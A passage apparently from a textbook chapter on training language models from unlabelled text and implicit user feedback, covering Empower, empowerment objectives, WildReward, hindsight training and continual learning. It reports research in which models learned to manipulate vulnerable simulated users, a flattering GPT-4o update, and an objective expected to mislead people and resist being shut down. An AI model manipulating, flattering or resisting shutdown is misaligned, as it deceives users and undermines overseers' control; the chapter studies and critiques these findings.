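Developers can also use a language model to turn a document into a question and answer. The model writes a question that makes sense without the document and extracts a short answer that a program can check. SWE-Universe similarly converted old pull requests into coding tasks with tests.

VeriFree and RLPR took their training questions from the same collection, which others had gathered from the web, but both teams still had to filter them. For RLPR, Yu and colleagues left out the mathematics questions and used GPT-4.1 to remove those that were too easy, which left 77,000.

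Checking short answers can be difficult too. Yu and colleagues found that rule-based programs made mistakes when grading test questions that weren't multiple choice, so they used language models instead. A task built from a document may still need a language model to judge the answers.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem but reward guessing. If a policy knows the answer to a fraction $p$ of questions and guesses among $k$ options on the rest, its pass rate is

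$$p + \frac{1-p}{k}$$

With four options and $p = 10\%$, the model passes 32.5% of the time, and 69% of its rewarded answers are guesses. With ten options, it passes 19% of the time, and 47% of its rewarded answers are guesses. More options help only if the wrong ones are plausible, and a person or a model has to make sure they are.

Somebody should also check that each question is clear and its stored answer is right. A question such as "What caused the delay?" may make sense only alongside the article. A specialist who spent five minutes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen questions would cost about $9,250 at $111 an hour. If 10% of those questions were faulty, the developer would know the overall rate to within about two percentage points, but would still have to find the faulty questions outside the sample.

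Converting existing text into a task that a program can check also changes what the task measures. With an essay on caring for elderly parents, for example, a program can check whether a model knows what the essay recommends, but it can't use that answer to check whether the recommendation is good advice for a particular family.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Existing text can affect a model's behavior before the model is trained on any reward. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems, including stories in which they deceive or attack people. A model that learns to predict this text may also learn that AI systems are likely to behave that way.

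In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behaviour noticeably more common, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

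The objective used in RLHF suggests one reason why they might persist. The KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to its starting model, and for two possible actions $A$ and $B$ the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

Suppose one starting model behaves badly 45% of the time and another 9%, and the reward for behaving well exceeds the reward for behaving badly by $2\beta$. After training, the first behaves badly about 10% of the time and the second about 1.3%. The gap shrinks from 36 percentage points to under 9, but the first model remains much worse. When good and bad behaviour earn the same reward, the original rates do not change. This calculation is idealised, and Tice and colleagues' post-training may not have followed it.

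Their results suggest that developers should pay attention to the text about AI that models train on, as well as to how the models are later rewarded. But the documents that reduced misalignment were synthetic, so this approach doesn't rely only on existing text. Developers still have to decide which behaviour the documents should depict, much as they have to decide which principles to write for a judge.

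They also have to test the resulting model. A misalignment score measures behaviour in a particular set of tests, and a model trained on many accounts of well-behaved AI may have learned what a good answer looks like on them. Human reviewers would need to examine what the model does on long tasks, preferably ones unlike anything in the documents.

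## Empower: training an assistant on text without labels

An assistant can also learn from existing text how much to write before it hands control back to the user. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) claim in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that their method, Empower, can align assistants using only offline text, without further human feedback or verifiable rewards. If they are right, developers could train some assistants without paying for labels, answer keys or tests.

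Coding assistants often suggest a large block of code that the programmer accepts and then has to fix because one part rests on a wrong assumption. An assistant could ask what the programmer wants, but questions interrupt the work. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make.

### Measuring influence

Empowerment is the degree to which a person's actions influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. It uses the mutual information between an action $A$ and the state $S$ that follows:

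$$I(A;S) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the entropy of the action, which measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do. $H(A \mid S)$ is the uncertainty left after the observer sees the result. Suppose a person is equally likely to press any of four buttons, and each opens a different door. The observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and has none after seeing which door opened, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If all four buttons open the same door, the mutual information is 0.

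The mutual information is also 0 if the person always presses the same button, even though the other three work. Klyubin and colleagues therefore defined empowerment as the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed using empowerment to train assistants. Inferring what a person wants is hard when many goals are possible, so the assistant tries to increase the person's control over the environment instead. Empowerment is difficult to compute, so *Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) used effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour and needs no search for the best way to act. Most of this earlier work took place in simple grids and video games.

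### From influence to predictable text

In Empower, the state is the text written so far, $c$, and the person's action is the next token, $a$. If $f$ is the future text, effective empowerment is

$$I(a; f \mid c) = H(a \mid c) - H(a \mid f, c) \;\le\; H(a \mid c)$$

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. If the next token is easy to predict, the person gains little influence by writing it, so an assistant might as well write it for them.

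Nobody knows the exact probabilities of a programmer's next token, so Ellis and colleagues use a language model's probabilities, $\hat{p}$, instead. They also look at only one token, the one that actually comes next in the text:

$$\hat{H} = -\log_2 \hat{p}(a \mid c)$$

This quantity is the token's surprise. Its average over many draws from the model's probabilities equals the model's entropy, but a single draw can be far off. If a programmer writes one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The one-sample estimate is 0.15 bits when the common token appears and 3.32 bits when the rare one does. Ellis and colleagues call the estimate rough but say it works well in practice.

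### The algorithm

To prepare the training data, a program does the following with each document:

1. It cuts the document at a random point.
2. A language model reads the part before the cut and gives the probability of each token after it.
3. The program adds up the surprises, token by token, and keeps the longest continuation whose total stays below a threshold $\eta$.
4. The kept tokens become the answer that the assistant learns to give when it sees the part before the cut.

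In symbols, the length of the kept continuation is

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{p}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut. The condition is equivalent to requiring that the whole continuation have a probability above $2^{-\eta}$. For $\eta = 0.32$, that is 0.80.

Suppose the next five tokens finish the first line of a loop and begin the instruction inside it:

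| Token | Probability | Total surprise so far (bits) | Probability of continuation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.62 | 0.33 |

The program keeps four tokens. The assistant learns to finish the line and leave the instruction to the programmer.

Because each token's surprise adds to the total, the threshold also limits length. If every token had a probability of 0.99, the program would stop after 22 tokens, even in the middle of routine code that involves no choice.

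Scoring takes little compute because the policy doesn't have to generate anything. Unlike VeriFree, Empower uses the probabilities only to choose which text to imitate, and then trains on that text with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

### Tests with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained three assistants, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on solutions to 4,138 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The untrained version of each assistant supplied the probabilities, given the code without the problem.

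They then tested the assistants on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, another collection of contest problems. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, simulated the programmer. In each round, the assistant suggested code, and Gemma accepted or rejected it and wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The two models had at most 50 rounds to solve each problem. The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer.

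One comparison was with assistants fine-tuned to write the next 20 tokens of the same solutions, however predictable those tokens were. Others used untrained assistants, either without a length limit or with a limit of ten tokens. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned on 20 tokens | Better of the two untrained versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
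| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |

Empower did best in every row, but these results don't match the average gain of 192% over a fine-tuning baseline reported in the abstract. With Gemma as the programmer, the gains over 20-token fine-tuning are 107%, 93% and 151%, an average of 117%. Only one row, with Llama models in both roles, comes close to 192%.

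Fine-tuning on 20 tokens is also a weak baseline. It teaches an assistant to keep writing past the point where it can know what the programmer wants, and the Llama programmer accepted fewer than a fifth of its suggestions. With that programmer, all three fine-tuned assistants did worse than an untrained one. Empower's average gain over the better untrained version was about 40%, and for Qwen3-8B the 2-point difference was about one standard error.

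Ellis and colleagues also tried to measure the programmer's effort. Their discounted pass rate gives an incorrect solution 0 and a correct one

$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} \,+\, 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}$$

A correct program that required the programmer to read 1,000 suggested tokens and write 400 would score 0.74. Empower also scored highest on this measure, but the weights on reading and writing are assumptions about how tiring each is. Ellis and colleagues report no result for a simulated programmer working alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of Empower's advantage comes from helping more and how much from interfering less.

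### Eighteen programmers

In the human study, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player walking across a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They first spent 25 minutes on the problem without help, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

One assistant was Llama 3.1 8B trained with Empower. The other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

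| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions shown per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

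The 78% who preferred Empower were 14 of 18 people. Ellis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.015, which matches a one-sided test that considers only whether Empower was better. A two-sided test would give 0.03. The result is probably not due to chance, but the true share of programmers who would prefer Empower could be between about 52% and 94%. The difference in relevance, 11 people against 7, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.240).

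The p-value for the acceptance rates is much smaller, at 0.0002. A test that treated the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent would give about the same value. But the data came from only 18 people, each with their own habits, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

Participants accepted fewer suggestions from Empower than from the other assistant, about 17 each compared with 21. Empower mostly just showed them less text, about 9,000 characters per participant compared with 27,000 (the number of suggestions multiplied by their average length). The deletions favour Empower less clearly, because participants deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion but Empower's suggestions were about half as long. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% from the other assistant.

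People may therefore have liked Empower because its suggestions were short and infrequent. A simpler assistant, such as an untrained model that stops writing when its confidence drops, might do as well, but Ellis and colleagues didn't test one. They also reported preferences and keystrokes, but not whether participants solved more of the problem, so it is still unclear whether the assistant made people more capable.

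### How much the method depends on people and other models

The theory assumes text written by people, but models generated the training text in these experiments. Gemma generated the solutions used to train the assistants that later helped it, and Llama 3.3 70B did the same for its own assistants. This probably made the simulated tests easier, because each assistant had trained on solutions from the same model it then helped. The study with people is better evidence on this point, since its participants had not written the training solutions.

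The team also did not remove incorrect solutions. Empower trains on whatever is predictable, so a mistake that Gemma often made could pass the threshold as easily as correct code.

Human feedback also helped determine the threshold. The simulations used 0.32, but participants in a pilot study tended to prefer an assistant trained with a threshold of 4, so the main study used that version. A threshold of 4 admits any continuation with a probability above $2^{-4}$, or about 6%, which is much looser than training only on obvious text. In the example above, the program would keep the fifth token and have 2.4 bits left for more.

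This feedback was cheap. A session with two assistants and a period without help takes 55 minutes, so even 18 people would need only 16.5 hours, or about $1,800 at the $111 an hour used earlier. Choosing one number takes far fewer judgements than training a reward model. But text alone did not determine how much the assistant should write, and the three models had already been through post-training.

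Ellis and colleagues removed the 192% claim and the words "at scale" from the abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The revised abstract refers to human-written text, although models wrote the solutions in the 2025 experiments. The project page still gives the 192% figure. There seems to be no independent replication yet.

### Predictability and importance

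Empower uses uncertainty as a sign that a choice matters, but a choice's uncertainty can easily differ from its importance. Suppose a programmer is equally likely to call a variable `total` or `result`. The entropy is 1 bit, although the program runs the same either way. Suppose also that 97% of programmers would sort a list in ascending order, but this program needs descending order. The entropy is only 0.19 bits, so by the upper bound the variable's name appears about five times as important as the order of the list.

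A predictable continuation may also be wrong. The model that scores the text isn't given the problem, so its confidence reflects what programmers usually write after similar code. If the training solution sorts the list in descending order, the model gives that choice a low probability and the program stops before it. But the assistant may have learned from many other solutions to sort in ascending order, and it may suggest this to a user who needs descending order.

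Some of this risk is harder to see in contest problems, because they have precise instructions and tests, and the programmer can undo a bad suggestion with a few keystrokes. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code differs in style and difficulty and may need a better way to estimate probabilities.

They also suggest extending the method to agents that automatically take actions the user would predictably take. Suppose a manager approves 98 of every 100 payments. Approval then has a surprise of only 0.03 bits, far below the threshold of 0.32, so the agent would learn to approve payments for her, even though the reason for asking her is to catch the two she would refuse.

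Users' approval may not reveal such problems. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that risked distorting users' beliefs or value judgements, or leading users to act against their own values. Users gave higher ratings to conversations where this risk was greater. This is only a correlation, and those conversations were very different from code completion, but it is a reason not to treat the 78% preference as a measure of empowerment.

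Fifteen minutes is also too short to show what happens as people come to rely on an assistant. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models reliance as the fraction $\varepsilon$ of a person's behaviour that follows an adviser's messages:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

In this formula $\eta$ is the rate at which each message builds reliance, not Empower's threshold, and $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades. If $\eta$ is 5% and $\delta$ is 2%, reliance settles at about 71%, even though the person is free to ignore every message. Oberman gives the example of somebody who follows driving directions for a year and can no longer find the route alone. The model is deliberately simplified, and nobody has fitted it to programmers. A programmer who lets an assistant write all the routine code might lose practice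 in the same way, or might instead have more time for design.

### Influence that nobody needs

Empowerment itself has a related weakness, because it counts the different outcomes a person can bring about, whether or not anybody would want them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant that maximises empowerment can therefore prefer to be useless.

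In their example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to act. The assistant can choose between two arrangements. In the first, the person controls seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step they can flip one switch or none, which gives eight options, so there are $8^3 = 512$ possible histories and empowerment is $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits. In the second, the switches are frozen, but the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 possible histories and 3.70 bits. The assistant chooses the switches, so the person can't reach any goal.

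Empowerment and the ability to attain goals are often correlated when the environment isn't designed to separate them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 simple situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, and found that the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.58. They point out that this set-up favours agreement because it contains no useless outcomes.

Empower only learns when to stop writing, so it can't build a board of switches. But its estimate has the same flaw, because it gives an arbitrary variable name as much credit as a useful choice with the same probability.

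### Effects on other people

An assistant can also give one person more control by taking it from somebody else. A scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this using small simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the way. They trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment and others to infer and serve the user's goal, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

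These are the percentages of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 random layouts for each row:

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants caused this harm without aiming to hurt the bystander. Some ended up on the square the bystander wanted to reach. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there, so clearing the corner didn't benefit the user.

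Inferring goals and empowerment did about equally well when the assistant could move only nearby boxes, but empowerment was clearly less harmful when the assistant could do more. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The assistants trained on empowerment already modelled the bystander as moving at random when they estimated the user's future options.

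One possible remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the ordinary objective had harmed the bystander. The combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

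Each document in Empower's training data records one author's choices, so the calculation leaves out bystanders, such as a colleague whose work depends on the same code.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different objective that covers both goals and other people. For each goal $g$ that a person $h$ might have, they estimate the probability $C_h^g$ that the person would attain it, reduced for delay. The person's power is

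$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} \big(C_h^{g}\big)^{\zeta}$$

with $\zeta$ above 1, so that reliable success counts for more than a gamble. With $\zeta = 2$, somebody who can attain any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power. Somebody who has only an even chance with each has 0. Useless switches add nothing unless a goal involves them.

They then combine everyone's power so that losses to the weakest count most:

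$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

With $\xi = 1$ and two people who each have 2 bits of power, $P$ is 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is the same but $P$ is about -0.09, so an assistant that maximised $P$ would not move the 2 bits from one person to the other. The full objective also discourages gambling with power and sharp drops in it over time.

Heitzig and Potham expect such a system to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions and to avoid overwhelming people with options. They also expect some less welcome behaviour. It might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate, and it would usually stop people from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help.

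The paper contains no experiments. Besides a collection of text, the objective needs a model of how the world responds to actions, a set of possible goals, and a model of how people would pursue each one. Developers would also have to choose $\xi$, which means deciding how much one person's power may grow at another's expense.

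## Feedback found in users' conversations

People constantly react to an assistant as they use it. A programmer pastes in an error message, a student rephrases a question the assistant misunderstood, and someone with a finished cover letter says thanks or just leaves. Developers get these reactions without paying for them, from the people the assistant is meant to serve, about whatever the model has just written. Researchers call them implicit feedback because users are trying to get something done, unlike paid experts, who write critiques for training.

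### What the replies contain

Much of the research uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) sampled 10,000 turns from it and used a language model to classify the message that followed each response. About 82% of these messages expressed no opinion of the response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier et al., 2026) used a different model to classify 238,636 English-language replies from WildChat and found almost the same proportions: 85% neutral, 14% critical and 1% approving.

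Peng and colleagues checked a sample of 200 messages by hand and found that 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous response. The other 14% were follow-up questions, which might mean that the response interested the user or that it was unclear.

Neither count includes users who left. The last response in a conversation gets no reply, so the log looks the same whether they got what they wanted or gave up.

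### Turning replies into labels

One way to use replies is to convert them into scores and train a reward model. Peng and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. A language model sorts each reply into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, engagement, or explicit satisfaction. If the evidence is weak, it chooses neutral.
2. A program looks for neutral replies that closely resemble an approving message within two turns, and relabels them as positive. This adds 12,310 examples.
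3. The language model rereads complaints about refusals. If the assistant was right to refuse, the complaint no longer counts against it. This changes 572 labels.
4. The program discards the remaining neutral replies, leaving about 186,000 labelled responses.

By the paper's figures, roughly 55,000 of the labels are positive. Explicit praise is so rare that most of these labels must come from users who kept talking about the same subject.

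Each label belongs to one response, so there are no pairs for the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model instead learns the order of the four remaining levels, numbered from 1 for rejection to 4 for satisfaction. It estimates the probability that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score for a response in context $x$ is

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This method doesn't require the step from rejection to correction to be as large as the step from engagement to satisfaction.

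The 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward chose the better response 70% of the time when the worse one had the more impressive style, compared with 63% for the best of eight older reward models trained on preference pairs. But Liu and colleagues' Skywork model of the same size, which was trained on curated data, scored 86.5% on this test. WildReward was also slightly worse than several of the older models at predicting which response people would prefer. Conversation logs can therefore produce a respectable reward model, but not one as good as careful labelling produces.

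With the 572 corrected refusals, the 4-billion-parameter version favoured refusing 90% of dangerous requests, compared with 29% without them. But they also lowered the share of harmless requests on which it favoured the helpful answer, from 97% to 72%. A small systematic error in how users react can evidently change a reward model's behaviour on a whole class of requests, and correcting it can cause the opposite error.

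Logs have an advantage over a small team of annotators because they contain feedback from many more people. With the amount of data held equal, reward models trained on feedback from ten times as many users performed better. Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to guide DPO training, and report improvements in mathematics, instruction following and creative writing.

### Using the reply as hindsight

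As with an expert's critique, turning a reply into a score throws away the reason for it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, take advantage of the fact that a model can often correct a response once it has read the user's complaint. Their method trains it to respond that way without the complaint:

1. The policy computes the probability of each token of the original response, given the conversation $x$ up to that point.
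2. The program adds the user's next message $o$ to the prompt, with a note that it comes from the future and should guide the answer.
3. The policy computes the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. Training makes tokens more likely if the user's message raised their probability, and less likely if it lowered it.

If the $i$-th token has probability $p_i$ in step 1 and $q_i$ in step 3, its advantage is

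$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The assistant says yes but continues into a full sentence, and the user objects. Suppose the policy gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.5 before reading the objection and 0.05 after. The comma's advantage is $\log(0.05/0.5) = -2.30$. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.8 to 0.9, its advantage is +0.12. Training therefore discourages the extra words while keeping the answer.

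Written as a loss, the objective is

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before token $i$, and the bar means that training treats the policy conditioned on the reply as a fixed target. This is a form of self-distillation, since the policy learns from a copy of itself that has the reply as extra context. It needs no reward model and no second response. In the paper's illustrations, when a user asks for an email and then sends an unrelated message, such as an arithmetic problem, that message barely changes the probabilities, so the policy learns almost nothing from it.

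Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat with visible signs of feedback. It contains about 20,000 conversations, but around 6,000 of them end after one response. The others provided about 50,000 replies. These are the scores before and after training, in per cent:

| Model | AlpacaEval | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard mathematics and coding (Arena-Hard) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
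|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's improvement there means it passed about six more of them. When the team instead used the same number of random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose by 1.4 points rather than 2.6, and its score on hard mathematics and coding fell slightly. Selecting conversations with clear feedback therefore seems worth the effort.

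The models did not improve by copying GPT-4. Ordinary fine-tuning on the logged responses cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, partly because many came from older, weaker models.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 200 interactions with a simulated user who wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original more than 95% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. But another Qwen model both simulated the user and judged the results, and describing the preferences in the prompt worked about as well.

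### Logs from coding agents

Users of coding agents usually say more clearly than other users do what went wrong, and they often know why. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team collected 125,528 trajectories from senior engineers who used a coding assistant in their daily work. Expert reviews at $37 each would have cost about $4.6 million, so the team had Qwen-Plus read the engineers' replies and assign labels instead. The model had to quote the words that supported each label, choose "neutral" when unsure, and record separately whether the engineer's criticism was fair.

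Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of users' replies were neutral, 20% were negative and 3.5% were positive, similar to the proportions in WildChat. More than half of the complaints were about errors in carrying out the task, and another fifth were about misunderstandings.

The Qwen Team decided against training a reward model on these labels, because they expected the policy to exploit its mistakes. They trained the policy directly on spans, where a span $S$ is everything the agent did in response to one user message. Each span has the score

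$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

which measures how much more likely the span has become since training began. With $z$ as the running average of these scores, the loss is $-\lambda_+\,\sigma(\beta(r(S)-z))$ for an approved span and $-\lambda_-\,\sigma(-\beta(r(S)-z))$ for a rejected one. The constants $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ set how much each kind counts. Minimising the loss makes approved spans more likely and rejected spans less likely, relative to that average. The policy learns from neutral spans by ordinary next-token training. This is a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only a good or bad label for each output.

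Span-level training scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same logs. The largest gain was on Aone-bench, a private company benchmark, where the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. The company's logs are also unpublished, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment or check how closely Aone-bench resembles the engineers' work. The 5.6-point gain on the public benchmark is therefore a safer guide to how much the method helps.

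Removing the criticised spans reduced the average score on three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 37.2%, while keeping them at 80% of their normal weight raised it to 44.4%. Many of these spans presumably contained competent work alongside the mistake.

### When learning on the job lasts

These experiments used fixed logs. An assistant that learns every day would affect its own later training data, so mistakes could build up. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this in 127 runs of up to a year. In most runs, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 requests a day in a simulated online shop. A simulated shopper reacted to each attempt, a judge chose which attempts to keep, and the model trained on those overnight.

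In the first comparison, only the judge changed. These are average scores out of 100 after 14 days:

| How the judge chose attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| True outcome of the purchase | 63 |
| Shopper's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| Model's own judgement | 27 |
| Model's own judgement after reading the shopper's reply | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly for about a week and then declined. In separate year-long runs, models that also read the shopper's replies peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes kept its gains.

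Kongsilp then tried a separate model that read the shopper's reaction and stayed fixed during the run. An early version, trained mostly on the WildReward labels, gave the maximum score when a shopper warmly thanked the assistant for trying and said they would look on their own.

A new version learned from a larger model's labels, but failed attempts that ended in thanks still misled it. When the simulated shoppers began to react more like people, three of its five runs collapsed after the first night because the shopping model had trained on one to three such attempts.

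Kongsilp next had the reader check whether a reply gave a clear verdict before scoring it. The share of polite complaints and farewells that it misclassified as successes fell from 15.8% to 1%, and four of the five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for models trained on true outcomes. Few of the attempts they learned from were failures, so the decline is still unexplained.

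Users' replies, even when read correctly, were an unreliable sign of success when users couldn't check the work. In a customer-service simulation, customers often thanked an agent that had made the wrong change in a database they couldn't see. As a result, 80% of the conversations accepted on the basis of customers' replies were failures. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the accepted conversations went from completing 23% of tasks to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, perhaps because most successful examples were airline tasks and its other skills suffered.

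All the users were simulated, and the shopping task mostly taught the model one simple skill. The model completed a purchase in 19% of the test tasks before training and 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but it didn't choose better products. A larger model with broader skills might not collapse after a few bad examples. Still, the results help explain why the coding logs were useful, since an engineer can run the code before replying.

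### Approval as a reward

Even users who can check an answer may prefer one that pleases them. For example, a user might ask whether 1900 was a leap year and, when the assistant correctly says no, insist that it was. If the policy tends to give in when contradicted, conditioning on the user's reply makes "no" less likely, and hindsight training then teaches the policy to say "yes" to the next person who asks. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the user's own hidden reward, which is a problem if that reward includes being told that one is right.

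In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the others. An average over all users could easily miss this behavior. Adding safety training or filtering the data with a model judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

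A similar problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new model, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

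In a January 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues found that riskier Claude conversations received higher ratings. A policy trained to raise those ratings could learn to create more of that risk.

User feedback does not always favour flattery. Peng and colleagues found that a reward model trained on user feedback was relatively good at ignoring impressive style, perhaps because people complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Developers can also have a model check whether a complaint is fair, as the Qwen Team did, although the method then depends on AI feedback again. Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. Politeness doesn't affect these actions, and they can reveal mistakes the user missed at first, but they take longer to collect and don't exist for most conversations.

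### Training against simulated users

Logged replies also respond only to what an older model wrote. To get replies to a new policy's outputs without exposing people to a half-trained assistant, developers use user simulators. Usually they ask a language model to play a person, as Ellis and colleagues did for Empower's programmer. Such a model tends to be unusually cooperative and well organised, so *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of simulator with one fine-tuned on users' messages in WildChat.

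They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant in conversations of up to five rounds, changing only the simulator. Two other language models scored each conversation, so the logs supplied realistic behaviour but not the reward. In May 2026 they reported a test with 283 people, who each chose between two assistants' responses over at least five turns of a writing task. They also used WildBench, a set of real requests with checklists that language models mark:

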